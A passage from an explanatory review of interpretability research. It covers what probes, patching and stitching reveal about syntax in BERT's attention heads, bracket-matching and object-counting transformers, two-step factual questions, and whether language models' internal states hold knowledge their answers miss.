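| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simpler information already allows, and a ceiling, the score that the full input could support. Here the floor is the score of a version of the probe that receives only word positions, so the 28.0 bits exclude whatever a word's position reveals about its likely links. The ceiling, estimated at 31.2 bits, is less certain because a better parser could raise it, which would lower all three percentages. The percentages are also approximate because the attentional probe and the larger network had separate position-only baselines.

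As a control, Pimentel and colleagues probed an untrained model that has BERT's architecture, and the attentional probe extracted much less of the tree. The probe therefore could not learn to parse from just any vectors that identify the words. This is stronger evidence than the part-of-speech results for ELMo, where probes on an untrained network did almost as well as probes on the trained one.

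The form of the probe also mattered. Earlier researchers looked for trees using a single matrix in place of K and Q, which gives the pair i, j the same score as the pair j, i. With this restriction, the best English result was only 23 bits. An attention head has separate K and Q matrices, so the earlier approach underestimated what a head could extract.

The pattern was similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. The estimated total was about 31 bits per sentence in Basque and Tamil but only about 15 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues suspect the Turkish total was lower because the Turkish sentences were the shortest, averaging ten words. Length may not fully explain the difference, since the Basque sentences averaged only three words more.

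### What BERT's own attention heads do

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's weights with those that BERT's own heads compute. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree, so none of the heads appeared to extract most of the tree, even though a head with BERT's architecture could.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, had found much the same in a larger version of BERT with 384 heads. For each word, they took the word to which a head gave the most weight and checked whether a dependency linked the two. For verbs and their objects, the best head was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for always guessing the most common distance between the two words and 12.9% for the best head in an untrained model. For adjectives and the nouns they modify, the best head was only slightly better than guessing by distance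 (84.0% against 78.7%).

Htut and colleagues tried to build whole trees from a single head's weights, but the trees were barely better than linking the words in a simple chain, even though the correct root was supplied. Further training on judging whether sentences are grammatical made no substantial difference. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) also found heads that specialize in particular grammatical relations but none that captures the whole structure.

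These results don't rule out that BERT uses the tree. Several heads may each cover part of it, with one following objects and another determiners. A head could also use syntax without reproducing the tree. For example, a head that helps a verb agree with a distant subject might give the subject a large weight and ignore the other links.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) provides some evidence that such heads matter. BERT abruptly developed heads that attend to grammatically related words, and only afterwards showed grammatical abilities in its predictions. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern for too long during training, BERT performed worse and did not develop the pattern later. This suggests the pattern helps the model learn, but the experiment didn't test whether the finished model relies on a complete tree.

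### Could extract and does extract

V-information is an upper limit on what a component extracts, and the actual amount may be far lower. V includes every setting of K and Q, while a real head has only one. If K were all zeros, for example, the head would give every word equal weight and extract nothing about the tree. The V-information would still be 28.0 bits, because V would be the same. Pimentel and colleagues say they don't know how far their estimates are above what real heads extract.

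The limit also applies only to a single head. Several heads together, or heads in successive layers with MLP blocks between them, could extract more. Researchers could choose a larger V to represent all of these parts, but training a probe of that size might fail to find the best function, which would make the estimate too low. Pimentel and colleagues expect this problem to be small for a single head and serious for a probe as large as BERT.

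Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use linear decoders to stand in for a brain area. Baker and colleagues note that such decoders can be too weak, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. The decoders can also be too powerful, because they may combine signals from many neurons when no single downstream neuron receives all of those signals.

### When two networks have the same information

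Whether two networks contain the same information also depends on V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) studies this with stitching. Researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a stitcher, a small map trained to translate between them. If the combined network performs as well as the second network alone, the first network's activations contain the information that the last part of the second network needs.

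Almudévar and Ortega prove that any loss in performance, measured by the logarithmic penalty, is a form of V-information, namely the usable information about the answer that the second network's activations add to the first's. V here contains only the last part of the second network, either alone or with a stitcher in front of it. This family is much narrower than the one for the attentional probe, because the last part keeps its existing weights. Stitching therefore comes closer to testing what a trained component can extract. It still doesn't show what either network uses in normal operation, where no stitcher translates the activations.

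One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks. Stitching often worked well in only one direction. An early layer can replace a later one if the stitcher can compute what the layers between them compute, but the later layer may have discarded information that the earlier one had. Similarity also depended on the maps allowed, and every pair looked at least as similar under general linear maps as under rotations alone.

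CKA and RSA, two common similarity measures, compare the geometry of activations without training a stitcher. In networks without convolutions, both closely tracked how well one layer could reconstruct another using only rotation and scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). A researcher who uses them therefore implicitly chooses V.

Almudévar and Ortega also found many pairs of layers that supported the same task almost equally well, although neither could be accurately reconstructed from the other. Such layers share the information the task needs but may differ in what else they keep. The experiments did not include transformers, but the mathematical point is general. Two models can be equally good at one task and still differ in the information available for another.

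## Brackets, object counts and two-step questions: information in the wrong place or too late

A component that could extract a piece of information may never receive it, because the information is at a position the component doesn't read or appears only in a later layer. Researchers have studied both problems in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they know what information each step needs, and in larger models that answer questions by combining two facts.

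### Matching brackets

In a balanced string such as "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which is called the top of the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. In the main test, the models had to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back, and they succeeded at least 98% of the time.

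The researchers probed the output of the second layer for the type of bracket at the top of the stack, for depth, which is the number of brackets currently open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and for distance, which is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The probe for the top of the stack was always right, even on strings longer or deeper than those in the training data. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Distance was only weakly decodable, because the probe's estimates tended to rise with the true values but had larger squared errors than always guessing the average distance would have given.

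Sharma and colleagues conclude from interventions that the models rely on attention to the top of the stack, and that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary. Blocking the second layer's head from attending to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random position. Removing the depth probe's directions from the second layer's output had no effect in the models where they report this test. Removing the distance probe's two main dimensions also had no effect, although removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

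This conclusion is too strong for depth and distance, because only the output map reads the second layer's output. The head has already found the matching bracket by then, so removing depth there doesn't test whether the head used depth to find it. The researchers also removed the probe directions from the vectors that the head uses to compute its attention scores. The share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 points, and they suggest that the head uses this information. But they report no random control for this edit, and removing eight random dimensions from the second layer's output had lowered accuracy by about 49 points.

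The accuracy measure tests which bracket closes a pair, but depth is more useful for predicting whether the string has reached its maximum depth or can end. Removing depth could therefore have harmed those predictions without affecting the score. Removing the probe direction for the top of the stack also did far less damage than blocking attention, although the output map can get the bracket type only from the edited vector. A small effect from removing a probe's directions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the information.

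Activation patching shows more clearly when the information arrives. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing bracket. They then copied activations from the original run into the position where the model makes this choice. Copying activations from before the second layer's attention step corrected none of the errors, which shows that the bracket type had not yet reached that position. Copying them from after that step corrected all of the errors, but this was guaranteed because no later step brings in information from other positions.

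One training run, however, produced a model that found the matching bracket in its first layer. In a similar experiment on subject-verb agreement, blocking attention to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth had retrieved some of the information in its first layer, and it failed only when the researchers blocked both layers.

### Counting objects

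Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and gives each patch a token. The final classifier computes the answer from an extra token called CLS. The model had 12 layers and counted one to ten black shapes without error.

The researchers patched activations between images with different counts and trained linear probes to read the total from single tokens. In the simplest case, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A. Patching B's token into the second image in an early layer changed the answer from 1 to 2, as one would expect. More surprisingly, patching A's token from the first image had the same effect in the middle layers, although A was already in the second image. By then, A's token must have contained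 some information about the rest of the image. The results depended on the layer and token:

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the total | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

The object tokens have no effect after the last layer because the classifier reads only CLS. In the layers just before the last one, attention could still carry information from the object tokens to CLS, but patching suggests that it no longer carries enough to change the answer. Patching CLS in the middle layers gives it the other image's count, but later attention steps probably keep adding information from the object tokens, which still reflect the original image. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary. They did not block the attention links, and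 doing so would test the account more directly.

A token can change the answer even when a probe can barely read the count from it, partly because the probe's task is harder. The probe had to distinguish ten possible totals, while in the simplest case patching only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. A single token may also hold only part of the count. When Huang and Chang patched one object's token from a three-object image into an image that contained only that object, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with the same trained model.

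### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call the intermediate answer, John Lennon, the bridge entity. Models often fail at such questions even when they can answer each half separately. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed that the model finds the bridge entity too late to use it.

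They created 82,020 questions and tested six models. For each model, they excluded questions it could answer with the song or the word "performer" left out, because it might not need the bridge entity to answer them. They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly.

The researchers looked for the bridge entity with a method called Patchscopes. It takes an activation from the question and inserts it in place of a word in a second prompt, which leads the model to describe that word. If the description names John Lennon, they count the bridge entity as present in the activation. The model does the decoding, so the method doesn't require training a probe.

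At the last token of "Imagine", this method found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5 when the model was right.

This order could cause errors if different layers can recall different facts. An early layer might recall Yoko Ono when the prompt names John Lennon directly. In the two-step question, the model identifies John Lennon only after several layers, and that information still has to reach the last position. By then the early layers have already run, and the later ones may not be able to recall the second fact.

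Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They recorded the activation at one position in a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The model then continued as usual, so the information passed through some layers a second time. They did this separately for the last token of the song title and the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer where the bridge entity first appeared and the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct:

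| Model | Layer, right answers | Layer, wrong answers | Corrected, title token | Corrected, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The results only partly support the explanation. The bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, though the difference was large in only some of them. Back-patching had its highest correction rate in Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Back-patching may therefore help for reasons other than a late bridge entity.

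The correction rates also use a lenient standard, counting a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs, and with that many attempts some successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues report no control that inserts an unrelated activation. They also say that back-patching is impractical for answering questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work, and that letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

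### Later tests of the explanation

Serval (2026) repeated back-patching with a control in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, had to count forward from a day of the week. It answered 96% of one-step questions correctly but only 36% of two-step questions, where guessing would give 14%. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the two best, using an activation from a question with a different answer as the control. In one run, patching from layer 19 to layer 10 gave 40.0% accuracy against 31.2% for the control. In a later run on new questions, this pair did no better than the control, while patching from layer 16 to layer 13 beat it by 8.6 points. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second step.

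Repeating the procedure doesn't help either. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched image information in models that process both images and text. When the researchers repeated the patch up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. They suggest that each round makes the activations less like those the layers normally receive.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from eight-layer transformers trained on made-up facts. The models learned every fact separately but saw only some of them combined into two-step questions. They could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-step training data. If they had learned the second fact only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, although the bridge entity was present by layer 5.

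The upper layers had not learned to do the second step for those facts. In a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer, which was almost exact for one-step questions but much less accurate for two-step ones. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as activations instead of words, substantially improved accuracy.

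They also trained a model whose upper four layers had the same weights as its lower four. The upper layers could therefore recall anything the lower layers had learned to recall, and the model succeeded on every type of two-step question. As in back-patching, information passes through the same weights twice, but this model learned to work that way during training. The experiment supports the idea that a bridge entity can reach layers that cannot use it, but does not show how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary text.

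In longer questions, however, the final answer can appear before the first bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps in *Layer-Order Inversion*. For four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal in two-step questions. They suggest that the wording of a long question can trigger likely answers before the model has worked through the steps.

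An answer decodable this early may have little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues found that in Llama 3, disrupting activations at the last token in early layers had a much weaker effect than disrupting those at the subject. In the older GPT-J, the last token mattered more. The early answer may therefore be a guess that influences the output mainly in weaker models. A more direct test would be to replace the unstated bridge entity with another and check whether the answer changes to match.

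How well a model combines facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o could not combine two made-up facts learned in fine-tuning without writing out the intermediate step, but could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens recalled single facts almost perfectly but barely developed two-step recall.

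Larger models do better on two-step questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. Two-step recall is therefore possible despite the order of layers, but a model needs layers that can recall the second fact after earlier layers have found the first.

### A value the model read but did not repeat

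A model can also fail to use information that was in its prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, which defined routing efficiency, calls this a procedural hallucination. In one of its tasks, the prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with long stretches of filler after each, and then asks for the value of KEY1. In another, it assigns three words to the same key in turn and asks for the first. The filler repeats a wrong word 12 times to make the tasks harder.

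The researchers ran 800 trials of each version on Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model. They trained a linear probe to identify the right word from the state just before the answer, using half of the trials. They then tested it on errors in the other half, counting only those where the model had chosen a wrong word from a list of about 50 candidates. The table gives the probe's accuracy on these errors:

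| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The paper describes the right word as "present but not used" and compares the 73.9% with a chance level of 2%, since there were about 50 candidates. This comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. Suppose the final state recorded both assigned words in the two-key task but not which key each belonged to. A probe could then pick one of the two and be right about half the time, or perhaps more often if it learned that the right word always came first and that the filler repeated the wrong one. The probe's success shows that the state contained information about the right word,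 but not that the model had linked the word to KEY1. Varying which key the question asks about would help show whether it had.

The 73.9% is also the highest of the four results. In the two-key task, doubling the filler reduced the probe's accuracy to 39.0%, so some of the information seems to have disappeared or become harder to read. The model's errors at longer distances may therefore come partly from lost information and partly from a failure to use what remains.

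Even in the best case, the information was hard to decode until late in the model. At the final layer, only the output map can still use it, and, as in the addition case, the map's weights, unlike the probe's, are not fitted to this one task. The model's scores for the candidate words may also still contain the information when its top answer is wrong.

The paper offers a mathematical test for unused information. If a probe's output has more mutual information with the right answer than the model's own choice does, the model is failing to use some of what its state contains. For M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε, the information in the model's choice is at least

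log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With 50 candidates and an error rate of 74.5%, this gives about 0.65 bits. The same formula gives about 3.3 bits for the probe. But the probe's figure comes only from errors, while the model's comes from all trials, and the researchers themselves treat the probe's figure as a rough guide. The 0.65 bits is also a minimum, so the model's choice could contain more. These numbers don't amount to a proof that the model left information unused.

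Patching provides some causal evidence that part of the failure arises in the information attention brings to the last position, before the output map computes word scores. The researchers compared failed runs with runs in which random filler replaced the repeated wrong word, and measured the *logit margin*, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong words. In a related Qwen model, copying the attention output of one late layer from the filler run into the failed run closed 18% of the gap in this margin.

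The paper also blames the late MLP blocks, because copying the last block's output in the same way made the margin worse. That result is evidence against this explanation, because if the block's output had caused the error in the failed run, replacing it with the output from the other run should have improved the margin.

Restating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 right answers in 400 trials. The model can therefore give the right word when it has a recent reminder. But the reminder supplies the information again, so this success doesn't show that the original information had survived until the end of the prompt.

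## Factual questions: whether a model's states hold more than its answers

A language model answering a factual question without access to documents relies on what it stored in its weights during training. A wrong answer may mean the fact is missing, or that the model stored it but failed to produce it. Several early studies found that probes judged the truth of statements somewhat better than the models' own answers did, and some researchers compared this mismatch to deception.

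Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such mismatches in two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 70% as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a linear probe on its states rated "no" as more likely. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
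- *"Deception"*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and do not mean that the model intends to mislead.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model and the probe do well on different questions.

With GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the model by less than 1 percentage point on yes-or-no questions from web searches, by 4.5 points on science questions and by 20.6 points on a set of true and false statements called CREAK. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe was unsure. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probe's advantage to better calibration, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. The CREAK result is also hard to interpret because GPT-J's own answers were right only 50.4% of the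 time, about the same as guessing, and a better prompt might have changed this.

### Knowledge as ranking

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, since it can change with the wording of the question or from one sample to the next. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They take a set of right answers to a question, a set of plausible wrong answers, and a function S that uses the model to score each answer. The model's knowledge is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

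K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

K works much like an AUROC computed separately for each question. Knowledge is perfect when K is 1.

The amount of knowledge that K measures in a model depends on the scoring function. *External* functions use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model marks the answer as correct when asked to check it. Their *internal* function was a linear probe on the model's state after it read the question and the answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal function gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

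They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another model judge them. If the correct answer from the dataset was not among the samples, they added it.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma's scores were:

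| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe correctly ranked all eight pairings of the two right answers with the four wrong ones. But it gave even the top-ranked answer a probability below one half, so perfect knowledge in this sense doesn't require a confident judgement that any answer is right.

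The probe gave a higher average K than any external function for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, so the models were better at checking answers than at generating them.

### Answers the model almost never gives

For 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, one of which was that the correct answer had a probability below 1%.

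Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's default answer, to 23.7%. About 44% of questions had a right answer among the samples, but the highest-scoring answer was wrong for nearly half of those questions. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

The added answers also differ from the others in coming from a database rather than the model, so the probe might favour them because they are tidy, complete names. A useful control would be to add a wrong name from the same database and count how often the probe ranks it first.

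A more basic limitation is that the probe reads a state the model computes after reading the candidate answer, and no such state exists when the model begins its own answer. The model may contain enough information to recognize "Volvo Buses" as correct even if nothing in its earlier states indicates that answer. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it is also computed after the model has read the candidate answer.

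Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined models' internal states before they answered. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and selected the cases where the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice. They tried to decode that token from the middle layers, counting it as decodable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. A trained probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of these cases, so some information about the right answer was often present before the model wrote anything.

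This did not mean the model was close to answering correctly. The researchers edited the final state to give the right token as much support as right answers normally have. The edit made it the top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures. Among failures in which the right token started about equally far behind, the edit worked less often on readable ones than on unreadable ones in all eight models. Even after a successful edit, most full answers were wrong.

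For some questions, a model answered correctly under one prompt format but not under another. Copying the state entering the late layers from the successful run into the failed one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The fact was therefore available to the model, but too little of it reached the late layers under the failed prompt.

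### Did the probe learn from its labels?

As with parts of speech, a probe might learn the facts from its labels instead of reading them from the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing test questions from the 2,000 training questions. For marriages, they also made sure that no training question asked about a person who was the answer to a test question, since the probe could otherwise have learned from training who was married to whom.

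The labels could still teach the probe what right answers tend to look like. The researchers trained it only on questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This should teach the probe to compare answers to the same question rather than detect which questions the model can answer. But each right answer was also the one the model gave by default, so the probe may have partly learned which answers the model is likely to give. This wouldn't explain the probe's success with right answers that the model almost never generates, because a probe that tracked likelihood would rank them near the bottom.

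Ruscio and Thompson tested the influence of labels more directly. They trained a control probe with a random candidate marked as correct for each question. It picked out the right token in only 10% to 15% of failures, at most about half the real probe's rate. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to earlier layers and needs no labels. It found the right token in 23% to 42% of failures. The trained probe's success is therefore unlikely to come from its labels alone. However, the logit lens, the trained probe and a third method all agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether a particular fact counts as readable depends heavily on the method.

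A probe also learns how to do the task from its labels, while the model usually has to answer without training examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, the model beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 points on the web questions. Much of a probe's advantage may therefore disappear when the model gets similar training. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) showed that the model's output scores can also contain most of what a probe finds when the task is to judge logical validity.

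In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by not using a probe. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could produce it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which gave the original answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

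Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This supports the idea that models store facts they often fail to produce. It doesn't show that those facts were present in the models' states when they failed, because the passage or the reasoning may have put them there.

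### Whose knowledge does the probe read?

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A successful probe may be picking up information about what the model knows, or only that the question is hard for any model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this by using one model's states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. They looked for *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about a model's correctness that an outside observer could not get from the question.

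The study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, the researchers trained a *self-probe* on that model's own states and *outside probes* on the other models' states. Every probe read the states at the end of the question, before the model answered.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no reliable advantage over outside probes, which matched them for all three models in maths and for two of the three in the factual tasks. Gemma's self-probes did better on facts, but Gemma's states were also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma's states may have represented the questions better.

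*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models that researchers fine-tuned to predict correctness. Qwen2.5 72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did when both models were given those answers. Without the answers, they did about equally well.

Ashuach and colleagues noticed that in the standard test, an outside probe could predict whether its own model would succeed and usually be right about the other model too, because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong.

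Self-probes now did significantly better in all nine factual comparisons, but outside probes did as well or better in maths. The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and began to grow at around layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's own recall of facts. Whether a model solves a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which outside probes can measure equally well.

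The self-probes had only a small advantage on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues report that it was about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.525 would count as 5%. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside source, the self-probes' advantage, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 and remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons. On TriviaQA, one of the factual datasets, the published figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing.

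The selection of questions also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Signs in Llama's states that Llama will be right normally suggest that Qwen will be right too, but on these questions they lead to the wrong prediction about Qwen. Part of the gap may therefore come from these wrong predictions. Outside probes could only make them if Llama's states held information specific to Llama, so the result still suggests that factual recall leaves model-specific traces. The same selection makes the maths result more convincing, because outside probes kept up there despite the disadvantage.

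### Difficulty, familiarity and truth

Much of what probes use to predict success seems to be information about the question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's states for this shorter text. On factual questions, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. The new probes may have detected that a topic is generally obscure, or that the model itself has learned little about it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared these two kinds of difficulty. Probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people found the questions, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

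*No Answer Needed* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It found that a single direction in a model's states predicted success on new kinds of questions better than a more flexible classifier that used embeddings from outside the model. However, the direction did not predict success on grade-school maths problems, and the outside classifier was a weaker baseline than the language models that Ashuach and colleagues used.

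Question difficulty can't explain the main result of *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question. The result would also stand if another model's states ranked the answers equally well, since both models could have learned the same fact. It would be in more doubt if a simple text classifier did as well without having learned the fact. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found such a case in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. A probe picked the correct one of two partly written answers to the same question in 71% of pairs, but a classifier that used only the words in the text reached 76%.

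A probe may also detect that a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not it recalls correctly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong but comes from a real association between Obama and Chicago. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if it depended on the name at least as much as the average correct answer did, and *unassociated* otherwise.

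Probes distinguished right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.69. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, since they chose associated errors for their similarity to right answers in one respect. A probe can sometimes do better. On the Volvo question, the probe ranked both Volvo answers first even though BMW's link to "B58" is also a real association.

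Associated errors were also harder for the model to learn to avoid. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions it had got wrong and still answer those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. The equivalent figure for associated errors was only 33%.

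## A model that always answers yes

A probe can also do better than a model's answers because the model's output scores are biased towards one word whatever the question. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its internal states still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

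### The logic problems

The problems used 30 patterns of deduction, each with 8 to 16 steps and each applied to 20 topics, which gave 600 valid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues paired each conclusion with a *foil*, an invalid conclusion that differed from the valid one by a single change in meaning. In 527 foils, the change turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The others swapped names or parts of the sentence, so that "the application builds and the module passes" might become "the module builds and the application passes". A language model wrote these foils and could have left traces that a probe would detect, so the researchers generated another 503 with fixed rules, and the tested model answered YES to all of those too.

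The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by learning what the valid conclusion of a particular structure looks like. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on every structure.

Methods that used only the text did much worse than the probe. Counting the words that a conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier on vectors from a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642. The probe scored 0.897 on the 73 foils that contained essentially the same words as the valid conclusion.

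Still, much of the probe's success had little to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the model's input, a probe on its states still reached an AUROC of 0.817, probably because many foils sound implausible on their own. Premises mattered most for foils that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model evidently does some checking against the premises, but less than the AUROC of 0.964 suggests.

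### From hidden state to answer

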